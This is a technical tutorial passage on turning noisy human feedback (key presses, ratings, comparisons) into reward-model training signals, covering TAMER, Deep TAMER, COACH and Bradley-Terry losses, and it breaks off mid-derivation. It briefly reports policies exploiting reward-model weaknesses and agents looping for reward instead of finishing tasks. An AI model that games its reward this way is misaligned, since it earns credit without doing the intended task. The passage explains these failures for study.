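# Turning noisy human feedback into training signals for reward models

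## What people supply and what a reward model needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a number called the reward measures how well it did, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. In chess or a video game, the rules supply that number. For most of what people want from a machine, no such rules exist, so a reward model supplies the number instead. A reward model is a learned function that takes a piece of behaviour and returns a number meant to predict how good people would judge that behaviour to be. Training a system on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through chatbots such as ChatGPT.

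People press a key while a robot moves, rate an answer four out of five, or pick the better of two answers, but they do not supply the reward function itself. Someone has to decide how to interpret each of these records as a number, and those decisions affect what the reward model learns.

### A robot arm and a chatbot

Two examples recur throughout: a robot arm that has to move a full mug from a table to a shelf, and a chatbot that has to answer a user who asks how to get limescale out of a kettle. The same vocabulary applies to both tasks.

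| Term | Robot arm | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| State: the situation | Joint angles and the position of the mug | The question and the answer so far |
| Action: what the agent does there | The motor command for the next tenth of a second | The next token, a word or a piece of one |
| Feature: a measured property of state and action | Tilt of the mug, distance to the shelf | Length so far, whether the text mentions unplugging the kettle |
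| Trajectory: the whole sequence | Everything from the first movement until the mug stands still | The complete answer |
| Segment: a short stretch of it | Two seconds of lifting | One paragraph |
| Policy: the rule for choosing actions | A mapping from positions to motor commands | The language model, which gives each possible next token a probability |
| Reward: a number for behaviour | Often one number per movement | Usually one number, once the answer is complete |

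An agent should care about more than its next reward, so training aims at the return, the sum of rewards along the trajectory. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, give the usual form, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that lie further off:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after it, and so on. Suppose the arm receives 0 for gripping the mug, then −1 for spilling a little and 10 for reaching the shelf. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is $0 - 0.9 + 8.1 = 7.2$; without discounting it is 9. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the average return the policy gets from that state, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference between them, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If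 the arm gets an average return of 6 from a certain grip, and 8 when it tightens the gripper first, tightening has an advantage of 2.

The correspondence is exact in theory but looser in practice. A person can watch a robot arm and react while it moves. A chatbot's answer often appears faster than anyone can read it, and people judge it after it is complete. This partly explains why robot researchers built methods around live key presses, while language-model researchers built theirs around judgments of complete answers.

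### Why people judge instead of writing the rule

A mug reward written by hand can teach the arm the wrong behavior. Rewarding height makes the arm hold the mug in the air forever. Rewarding closeness to the shelf makes it ram the mug into the edge. A penalty for spilling may teach it not to touch the mug. Poole and Lee call this the alignment side of the problem, where alignment means learning the task as a person intended it. They distinguish it from aptitude, which is the ability to learn the task at all.

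For the chatbot, there is not even a plausible first formula. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF and post-training (the training that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text), Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different commercial chatbot, and asks which is better. There is no answer key, but most readers will have an opinion. Lambert argues that such opinions are worth collecting because judging is far easier than generating, and people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. The same holds for robots. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) write in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a trainer "needs only to be a good judge of performance" and need not be able to do the task.

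### The raw measurements

Poole and Lee sort feedback by how it reaches the machine. Explicit feedback is deliberate, such as a button press or a simple spoken word. Implicit feedback comes through social cues like the face and the voice, and intrinsic feedback through biological signals, which a person gives off largely without meaning to. The measurements in use are these:

| Measurement | What it records |
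|---|---|
| Button or key press | Approval or disapproval at one moment of ongoing behaviour |
| Slider | A position on a continuous range, which the person can move as the behaviour unfolds |
| Rating | A grade for one piece of behaviour on its own, for instance 1 to 5 |
| Comparison | Which of two behaviours is better, sometimes also by how much |
| Thumb up or down | One bit about one answer |
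| Click | Which of the items on show a person chose |
| Facial expression | Movements of the face that may go with pleasure or displeasure |
| Tone of voice | Loudness, pitch and length of an utterance, apart from its words |
| Brain activity | Voltage at the scalp, including a characteristic response to seeing an error |

Involuntary signals are attractive because they take no effort to give, and people tire of pressing keys. Li and colleagues describe earlier studies in which trainers gave plenty of feedback at the start and very little later. In their own experiment, at an Amsterdam science museum, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained an agent to play a version of the video game Mario while a camera recorded their faces. The agent learned only from the visitors' key presses, because reading faces accurately in real time proved too hard in that setting. Afterwards the researchers trained a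 neural network to predict the key presses from the faces, and in simulation an agent could learn from those predictions alone. Telling visitors that their faces would count made the predictions more accurate because people exaggerated their expressions, but this also made the signal less involuntary. A network trained on key presses also reproduces the errors in those presses and adds its own.

Tone of voice has a similar weakness, since a raised voice is decent evidence that something went wrong but poor evidence of how wrong it was. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024) had 14 teachers guide a simulated taxi around a grid with only the words "yes" and "no". The teachers believed the taxi was responding to their voices, but a second participant, who did not know the task, was steering it. Thirteen of the 14 said "no" more loudly than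 "yes", but loudness correlated significantly with the advantage of the move being commented on for only three teachers.

Brain signals offer precise timing. An electroencephalograph, a cap of electrodes on the scalp, can pick up an error-related potential, which Poole and Lee describe as a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after a person notices a mistake, followed by a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Other brain activity and stray electrical noise overlap with this response, so here too a classifier has to estimate whether it occurred.

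### Four decisions between a signal and a reward model

Before using a judgement for training, the designer has to decide which states and actions it was about and how much of it each one receives. Researchers call this credit assignment. Suppose a trainer presses "good" 6.2 seconds into the mug task, after the arm has sent about sixty commands. The trainer needed time to see, judge and move a finger, so the press probably concerns something slightly earlier, and methods for live feedback spread it over a window of recent steps. Similarly, a thumbs-down on the kettle answer covers several hundred tokens, though the user may have disliked only one sentence.

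Li and colleagues survey several interpretations of what a press measures. In TAMER, the method they used, it measures the immediate reward in the trainer's head. Other lines of work treat it as an advantage or as a label for whether the action was the best one available. These interpretations have different consequences when the trainer stops pressing, as might happen once the arm grips the mug correctly every time. Treating that silence as a reward of zero would make the correct grip worthless, but an advantage of zero would be accurate because the arm is doing exactly what it does on average.

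The designer also has to turn the record into a training target (the value or label that the reward model should reproduce) and choose a loss (the penalty for missing it). The press might become the target +1, with the squared error $(\hat r(s,a) - 1)^2$ as the loss, where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. A comparison doesn't supply a target score, so the usual loss when the annotator, the person supplying the feedback, prefers A is $-\log \sigma(\hat r(A) - \hat r(B))$. This loss is based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in scores. Turning feedback into targets can discard information. Annotators for Anthropic's early Claude models marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, but Lambert reports that nearly everyone now reduces such grades to "chosen" and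 "rejected" before training, so a slight preference and a strong one produce the same target.

Finally, the designer has to decide how much to rely on the recorded labels, and can weight some more than others, soften them or discard them. Each recorded label is judged against the clean label, the one the annotator would give if the measurement had no error. The flip rate is the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of the clean one. The interface affects this rate. A scale without a middle option forces annotators to pick a side even when they see no difference, so some of its labels are random. Adding a tie option lets annotators report that they see no difference.

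The clean label is usually unobserved, and sometimes it may not exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a single number can represent someone's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be cyclic when the options are complex. Some disagreement is therefore not measurement error, though the labels can still be useful.

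### Noise, bias and sparsity

Noise is error with no consistent direction, while bias is error that favours some property of the behaviour being judged. Feedback is sparse when it covers only a small part of the possible behaviour. Having the same people judge more of the same material removes only the noise.

Take two answers to the kettle question. On a ten-point scale the short one deserves a 6 and the padded one a 5. Each rating misses by about 2 points in a random direction, and on top of that annotators add 2 points for length to the padded answer without noticing. One rating is then

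$$y_i = q + b + \varepsilon_i$$

with $q$ the true quality, $b$ the bias and $\varepsilon_i$ the random error. The typical error of an average over $n$ independent ratings, leaving the bias aside, is $2/\sqrt{n}$: 1 point with four ratings, 0.2 with a hundred, 0.02 with ten thousand. So the random part vanishes. But the averages settle on 6 for the short answer and 7 for the padded one. With four ratings apiece the ranking was still in doubt; with ten thousand the data establish the wrong ranking almost beyond question. As for a third answer, one that sets out the steps in a table and that nobody rated, the twenty thousand ratings contain nothing about it directly. The reward model will still give it a score, by extrapolating from whatever features it shares with the other two.

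Comparisons behave similarly. With a flip rate of 20 percent, one vote gives the clean label 80 percent of the time, a majority of three votes about 90 percent, and a majority of eleven about 99 percent. This works only if people err independently. If all eleven annotators favor longer responses, a majority vote won't remove that bias.

It can be hard to tell from the records which kind of error is present. Knierim and colleagues counted significantly more "yes" than "no" across their teachers, in line with earlier work, and call this a positive bias. But the same count could come from generous teachers or from a taxi that was mostly going the right way.

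### Human-trained reward models in 2026

Developers now prefer to check results with a program when they can. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on checkable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of post-training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, gives the practical reasons: a test suite returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws the policy can find. The guide advises making a task checkable if at all possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

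Rubrics meet part of the remaining need. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how they work: a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges the answer on each one, and a formula combines the verdicts into a reward. No person needs to look at the individual answer, but the result depends heavily on the judge. AI-written labels can also replace human ones when training a reward model.

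The chip maker NVIDIA publishes its training recipes in unusual detail, and they show how human preferences are still used. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, followed later by a separate RLHF stage to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. By October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) described training the larger model on both together, with each sample sent to either a checking program or a reward model. NVIDIA then trained several specialist "teacher" models and passed their skills to one student model. The teacher for chat and human preferences, which learned mainly through RLHF, received 20 percent of the prompts in the first round of this transfer and 30 percent in the second. These percentages don't measure how many human judgements were used, but they are large enough to show that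 RLHF is still a substantial part of training.

The reward model in such a pipeline is often generative, meaning that it is a language model that reasons about the answers in writing before it scores them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a reward model trained with the HelpSteer3 framework and RLHF data that combine HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, with votes from the public comparison site Arena and a synthetic safety set. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller than the policy, and that written reasoning helps but leaves substantial failures. NVIDIA therefore built the reward model from Ultra itself and gave it more training data.

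Other laboratories disclose less. Google's (2026) summary of Gemini's training data and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list human-preference data among the post-training material, but neither passage gives an amount. Lambert considers the collection of preference data the most opaque part of the modern pipeline. He says a typical contract with a data vendor is worth about half a million dollars, and that much of the data in the first batches is thrown away.

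*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, drops the conventional reward model, which learns from large numbers of human labels and outputs only a score. For tasks that are hard to check, it uses rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy network itself serves as that model, learning to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek reports better performance from "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The method still relies on people, but on far fewer of them, and a mistake in one of their labels has fewer others to average it out.

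## Matching real-time signals to the actions they judge

A person who watches an agent and presses "good" or "bad" always responds a little late, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime. The robot arm with the mug sends ten commands a second, so a trainer who reacts in half a second responds about five commands after the one they are judging.

Mistimed feedback does harm only when the arm's behaviour changes. If the arm lifts steadily for three seconds, a press matched to the wrong tenth of a second is still matched to lifting. But if the arm tilts the mug and then corrects the tilt, the "bad" meant for the tilt may arrive during the correction. A reward model trained on the recorded timing then learns to penalise corrections.

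### Dividing one press among recent steps

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) presented TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method for learning from a trainer's button presses. In their experience, a trainer can label each action separately when actions are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second. For fast tasks, TAMER assumes that each press judges a single step, but that the step is unknown.

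The designer therefore supplies a delay density $f$, a curve that describes how likely each reaction time is. Knox and Stone set it to zero below 0.2 seconds, on the assumption that people cannot respond faster. The credit of a step is the probability that the press was about that step, which is the area under the curve over the time the step occupied:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

The steps are numbered backwards from the press, so step 1 is the most recent. Step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, with $t_0 = 0$. The credits add up to 1.

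Mountain Car, a standard test problem, shows how this works. A simulated car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth until it is fast enough to climb out. It acts about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely, which gives the density a height of 2.5 per second. If the press comes just as a step ends, the credits are:

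| Step, counting back | Time before the press | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The most recent step gets nothing, because nobody could have reacted to it yet.

The reward model here is linear. It multiplies each feature of a state and action by a weight and adds the results, $\hat r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is the list of features and $w$ the list of weights. When a press of value $h$ arrives, TAMER averages the features of the recent steps according to their credit, compares the press with the score of that average, and moves the weights to shrink the difference:

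$$\bar\phi = \sum_i c_i\,\phi_i, \qquad \delta = h - w\cdot\bar\phi, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,\bar\phi$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how far the weights move. Suppose the model has only two features, "pushes right" and "pushes left", and the car pushed right in steps 4 and 3 and left in steps 2 and 1, counting back from the press. The averaged features are 0.75 for right and 0.25 for left. With all weights at zero, a press of +1 produces an error of 1, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ the weights become 0.15 for right and 0.05 for left. A method that credited only the latest step would have rewarded pushing left. If the same thing happens again, the model predicts 0.125, the error is 0.875, and the weights move a little less. The real agent had features tied to regions of position and speed, so it could learn to push right in one part of the valley and left in another.

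A TAMER agent picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up predicted feedback over the future, because TAMER assumes that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences before calling it good. Choosing actions this way usually provides enough exploration too. If the agent keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps pressing "bad" until the agent predicts better feedback for another action.

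When the trainer presses nothing, $h$ is zero and TAMER makes no update. Knox and Stone reason that a silent trainer may be distracted, or may have left because the agent already behaves well. Training on a target of zero would instead pull the weights of 0.15 and 0.05 towards zero. But skipping the update means that TAMER also ignores meaningful silence, such as when a trainer finds an action not worth a comment. In the grid-world experiments of *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, however, Knox and Stone (2014) used a version that updates at every step, with or without a press.

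In the best-known TAMER result, human feedback helped agents learn Tetris quickly but did not make them strong players in the end. Nine people each trained agents, with two practice runs before the one that counted, and by the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. The fastest published competitor that Knox and Stone list cleared about 5 lines at that stage and reached 50 after 120 games. Methods that search directly over policies cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the TAMER trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they could not get the agent to play any better.

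The Tetris result also provides no evidence about delay. The agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could label each placement and the experiment left out the credit calculation. The Mountain Car experiment included it, and nineteen people trained agents that beat a conventional learning algorithm tuned for quick results. A version of that algorithm tuned for twenty episodes caught up after about five. Knox and Stone did not run TAMER on Mountain Car without the credit calculation, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

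### Fitting each step separately

A linear model depends on good features, and the raw pixels of a video game are poor ones. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the linear model with a neural network that scores actions from the pixels of the Atari game Bowling. They also changed the loss. TAMER compares a press with the credit-weighted average of several scores, while Deep TAMER compares it with the score of each state-action pair separately and weights the squared error by the credit $c$:

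$$\ell = c\,\big[\hat r(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

Suppose a press of +1 could be about either of two steps, each with credit 0.5. Under TAMER's loss, scores of 0 and 2 fit perfectly, since their average is 1. Under Deep TAMER's loss, both scores miss by 1, and only scores of 1 and 1 give no error. Over many presses, Deep TAMER's score for a state-action pair settles at the credit-weighted average of every press that might have been about it. A harmless movement that usually comes just before a spill will therefore score badly too, unless it also occurs near actions that trainers reward. TAMER's loss can in principle separate the harmless movement from the spill if the two appear in varied combinations, but it can also settle on wrong scores that happen to fit the feedback. Warnell and colleagues suspect that Deep TAMER's loss is closer to what trainers mean, but they did not compare the two losses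 on the same network.

Two further changes made learning possible within a short session. Before collecting any human feedback, the researchers trained part of the network to compress a pair of game screens, 51,200 pixels, into 100 numbers, so that the feedback only had to train the small remaining part. They also stored every feedback press with the steps it might concern and reused these records throughout the session, so the network could update every 10 steps even though trainers gave feedback only about once every 25.

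Nine people trained an agent for 15 minutes each, which produced around a thousand presses per session. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after about seven minutes, and by the end they had passed the score of a professional game tester. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did. Original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same pixels, which Warnell and colleagues attribute to its linear model. Since the network, the stored records and the loss all changed together, the result supports the combination but doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

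### When the assumed delay is wrong

In Bowling, most trainers waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues had assumed a uniform delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds, which puts more than half of the credit on steps over two seconds old. They also tried a curve that Knox and Stone had suggested, which peaks early, averages roughly half a second, and gives only about 1 percent of the credit to steps that old. The eight people who trained under this curve got worse results than the nine under the uniform one. The comparison was small, but a plausible explanation is that the delay includes the time a consequence takes to become visible, which a curve based on reaction times leaves out.

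A delay density therefore has to suit the task, and designers still set it by hand. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) compares credit windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds in a navigation task and reports success rates of 0.688, 0.708 and 0.758. The standard deviations are all above 0.4 and each rate is based on five training runs, so the ordering could easily be due to chance.

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) measured what happens when a learner ignores feedback delay. They used a simulated trainer in a small maze so that they could control the delay exactly. The trainer gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 when it did not. In the delayed condition, 30 percent of the signals came immediately, 60 percent came one step late and 10 percent came two steps late. One learner, a deep Q-network (DQN), estimated the value of each action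 from the maze's own rewards. Another used the same network but added the trainer's feedback to those rewards.

The added feedback made learning faster when it arrived without delay. One or two steps of delay were enough to cancel the benefit of a trainer who never made a mistake, and the learner then did about as well as one that had no feedback. Arakawa and colleagues also write that ignoring delay can make feedback harmful, though in the maze results they describe, delay only removed the benefit.

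Their own method, DQN-TAMER, keeps two models apart. One estimates long-term value from the environment, the other predicts human feedback in the manner of Deep TAMER, and the agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum:

$$a = \arg\max_a\;\big[\alpha_q\,\hat Q(s,a) + \alpha_h\,\hat r(s,a)\big]$$

The weight $\alpha_h$ shrinks a little at every step, so the trainer guides early exploration and the environment's rewards dominate later. The method wrongly assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely, but it still beat the alternatives, and this rough guess about the delay worked much better than no guess. In a demonstration, a small robot car learned to navigate a physical maze from a person's facial expressions, even though the software that read them confused positive and negative feedback about 15 percent of the time.

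Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, simplified the problem by changing the interface. Their trainers hover a mouse over a window, and the pointer's height gives a continuous rating, so there is no isolated press to divide among steps. The software shifts the ratings back by a constant delay, two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two maze games, and then adds them to the environment's reward. The same simple addition failed in the delayed maze, but here the timing is corrected first. While the person is rating, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and after ten minutes it replaces the trainer.

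Fifty people with no knowledge of the method took part, while most earlier studies had used fewer than ten. In bowling, all methods did about equally well. In the two maze games, where the agent sees only part of the maze and has to find a treasure or catch another player, GUIDE reached success rates up to 30 percent higher than the same learning algorithm without a trainer. Averaged across all fifty people, it beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 points. That last comparison somewhat overstates the interface's benefit, because GUIDE also learned from the environment's rewards, while Deep TAMER had only the human ratings.

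Zhang and colleagues found the constant time shifts by trying the tasks themselves, but one of their results suggests that a single shift doesn't suit everyone. Participants with quicker reflexes trained better agents in the fast hide-and-seek game, probably because their ratings lined up better with the actions. For a slow participant, a one-second shift leaves every label late by the same amount, and more data from that person will not correct the delay.

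### What a press measures

All of these methods try to find the step that a press refers to. They also assume that the trainer would always give the same feedback for the same action in the same state. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with a virtual dog.

Online participants had to teach the dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples of each. After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50 and +50, labelled from a mild electric shock to treats. A script controlled every move, so the dog learned nothing from the feedback. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a long detour, and a good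 dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved according to its group for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the alright route, and the researchers compared the three groups' feedback on its first step.

Since the step was identical for everyone, a fixed reward predicts the same feedback in all three groups. An advantage does not, because it measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. Suppose the bad, alright and good routes have values of 2, 6 and 8. The alright route is then 4 better than a bad dog's habit and 2 worse than a good dog's:

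| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median | Advantage in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 6 − 2 = +4 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 6 − 8 = −2 |

The same step earned praise after bad behaviour and a scolding after good behaviour, so the feedback cannot be a fixed reward, at least for this task. It matches an advantage only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual alright route has an advantage of zero, yet it received the most negative average feedback. The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant. Perhaps participants expected the dog to improve and punished it when it did not. Trainers clearly judge an agent against its past behaviour, but they may not use its average past behaviour as the exact baseline.

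A reward model that sees only the state and the action has to give this step one score. If it were fitted by squared error to equal numbers of people from each group, that score would be about −6, which matches none of the groups' ratings. Ratings also drift within a single session as trainers raise their standards, so *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) uses GUIDE's ratings only to compare moments within the same five seconds.

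MacGlashan and colleagues chose to drop the reward model. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each piece of feedback $f$ to adjust the policy directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, $\theta$ is the vector of the policy's adjustable parameters, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which changing $\theta$ makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves $\theta$ in that direction and negative feedback moves it the other way. Ordinary reinforcement learning often makes the same update with an estimated advantage in place of $f$. If the trainer's feedback is the advantage, COACH therefore has the standard guarantee that the policy converges to a local optimum.

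Interpreting feedback as advantage also explains why trainers stop giving it, since an action that has become a habit has an advantage of zero. But tiredness would explain this equally well. The dog experiment is better evidence for the advantage interpretation because trainers switched from praise to punishment, which tiredness would not explain.

The two readings lead to different behaviour on a real robot. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay put when it saw a pink ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first rewarded staying with many rapid presses, which added up to a large reward, and then taught it to drive forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded this with a single press, it drove off. TAMER had treated the single press as a new, lower target for staying. If staying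 scored 5 and driving scored 3, a target of 1 could pull the score for staying below the score for driving. Under COACH, any positive feedback, however small, makes staying more likely.

### Passing feedback further back

COACH needs its own answer to the delay. It looks back a fixed number of steps $d$ and keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older ones gradually fade:

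$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

Each step multiplies the old record by the decay rate $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, and adds the newest eligible action with weight 1. Feedback then acts on the whole record at once. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so setting $d = 6$ skipped the last 0.2 seconds. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the actions before that have weights of 1, 0.95, 0.90 and so on, halving about every half second. TAMER's credits for a press sum to 1, while the weights of this trace sum to 20, so a press can strengthen a long run of actions without having less effect on each one.

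The trainer also had a +4 button with $\lambda = 0.9999$. At that rate, an action from two minutes earlier keeps about 70 percent of its weight. Every behaviour took less than two minutes to train, so one press could reinforce everything the robot had done. The trainer used this button to teach by luring. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4 when it arrived, which reinforced the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder with no ball in sight.

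COACH learned all five behaviours that MacGlashan and colleagues tried, while TAMER learned three and failed at the two that required combining earlier lessons. The test was informal, with one of the researchers as the only trainer. COACH's long trace may also explain part of the difference, since TAMER had no way to reward a long stretch of behaviour.

A much larger study suggests that matching feedback precisely to actions matters less when the actions are slow. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) had people type instructions to an agent in a card-collecting game and press "good" or "bad" while it carried them out. They moved each press back 0.2 seconds and gave each action a reward with the sign of the presses that then fell within it. Only 63.1 percent of actions received feedback this way. When they gave actions without feedback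 the reward of a later action, up to eight actions ahead, the share of actions with a reward rose to 82.2 percent, and the share of wrong rewards stayed at about 7 percent.

Over eleven rounds of use and retraining, with 46,573 instructions in total, the share the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7 to 82.1 percent. Part of the gain came from users learning to give instructions the agent could handle. When Suhr and Artzi brought back the original agent at the end, without further training, it scored 70.4 percent.

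In a separate comparison, the version that passed rewards backwards led the simpler version by 80.3 to 78.1 percent in the third round, but the simpler version soon caught up. Discarding all negative feedback hurt performance more. By the fourth round, the version without negative feedback reached 76.8 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for the one that kept it.

Both the trace and this backward passing rely on recency, so they are of little use when a person judges a whole trajectory, because the time of the press doesn't indicate which step was at fault.

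### Why summed feedback can reward stalling

Treating each press as a reward and maximising the return, as reinforcement learning normally does, often fails badly with human feedback. Suppose a trainer gives the robot arm +1 whenever the mug moves towards the shelf and stays silent when it moves back. Five moves bring the mug to the shelf, and putting it down earns +10 and ends the task. Delivering the mug earns 15 in total, but moving it forward and back earns +1 every two steps indefinitely, so the arm can collect more by never finishing the task.

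Researchers call this a positive reward cycle, a loop of behaviour that has a positive net reward and that the agent can repeat without end. The damage depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, delivery is worth about 10 and the loop about 5, so the arm delivers the mug. With $\gamma = 0.99$, delivery is worth about 14 and the loop about 50, so the arm never puts the mug down.

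Trainers create such loops because they tend to give more positive than negative feedback. In two earlier experiments that Knox and Stone re-examined in 2014, 45 of 46 trainers did so in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive feedback overall even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game. In the taxi study by Knierim and colleagues, teachers also said "yes" more often than "no".

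This generosity is also hard to explain if feedback is an advantage. The advantages of a policy's own actions average to zero because they are measured against the policy's average return. A trainer who is slow to notice the agent's progress would give somewhat more praise than blame, but that can't explain praise for an agent that barely improves. Real feedback seems to include both a comparison with the agent's past behaviour and some encouragement.

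Knox and Stone tested how often the loops cause trouble with 19 reward models that people had trained in Mountain Car. They used a learning algorithm to maximise the reward each model predicted, at different discount factors. With $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, a car that never reached the top. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 did. The predicted human reward rose as performance collapsed, so the failures came from the objective rather than the algorithm.

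The trainers whose feedback produced those models had taught an agent that cared only about immediate feedback, and they might have given different feedback to a more far-sighted one. So the researchers also had 42 people train an agent live in a small maze, each at one of five discount factors. Trainers did adapt, and at the highest discount factors most of them gave more punishment than reward. One reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Success still fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one positive cycle.

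TAMER avoids the trap by setting $\gamma$ to zero, but its agent then needs guidance at every step. Knox and Stone also tested making the task continue after success. If the arm gets a new mug each time it delivers one, repeated delivery earns 15 every six steps, an average of 2.5 per step, compared with 0.5 for rocking back and forth. In the maze, this change allowed agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ to learn well, and they learned something about the goal as well as the route. When the researchers blocked the usual path, 9 of 19 successfully trained agents at this setting found another way, while no agent trained with $\gamma$ below 0.9 did. The change worked less well when the agent planned mostly over nearby places instead of the whole maze. Early praise then made familiar places look better than unexplored ones, and many agents stayed in the familiar places.

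COACH also has a problem with discounting. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines how it behaves with two kinds of feedback other than advantages: the immediate reward of an action, and a 1 or 0 for whether the action was the one the trainer wanted. COACH's update contains no discount factor, so with either kind it behaves as if $\gamma$ were 1.

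Shah and colleagues give an example with a starting point and two exits. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once and nothing more. Left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$, so it is the better choice only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.6. COACH goes left whatever the value of $\gamma$. Shah and colleagues expect the original algorithm to work as intended with advantage feedback.

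E-COACH, a variant of COACH, multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and lets the trace build up without fading. It provably converges under all three kinds of feedback (immediate rewards, advantages and a 1-or-0 signal), which is useful because a designer rarely knows in advance which kind a trainer will give. In a simulated ten-by-ten grid, E-COACH did well with all three, while TAMER did well with the 1-or-0 signal, struggled with advantages and failed with immediate rewards. The proofs assume that the trainer sticks to one kind of feedback and gives it consistently and without delay.

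## Learning a reward from comparisons

Comparisons avoid two of the problems with live feedback. Annotators choose the better of two finished clips, so there is no reaction time to correct for. A strict trainer and a generous one might rate the same lift of the mug 4 and 7, but they can still agree that it was better than another lift. Because a choice doesn't provide a target score, the standard method trains the model to predict the choice. It assumes that people choose according to hidden scores, with some error, and searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

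### From hidden scores to choice probabilities

Suppose every option has a fixed score $r$, and an annotator perceives that score plus a random error $\varepsilon$. The annotator picks A if $r_A + \varepsilon_A$ is larger than $r_B + \varepsilon_B$. Economists call this a random-utility model. The distribution of the errors determines how often the annotator picks the option with the higher score.

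The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. To find the probability that A wins, take each value $u$ that A might seem to have, multiply its density by the probability that B seems worse than $u$, and integrate:

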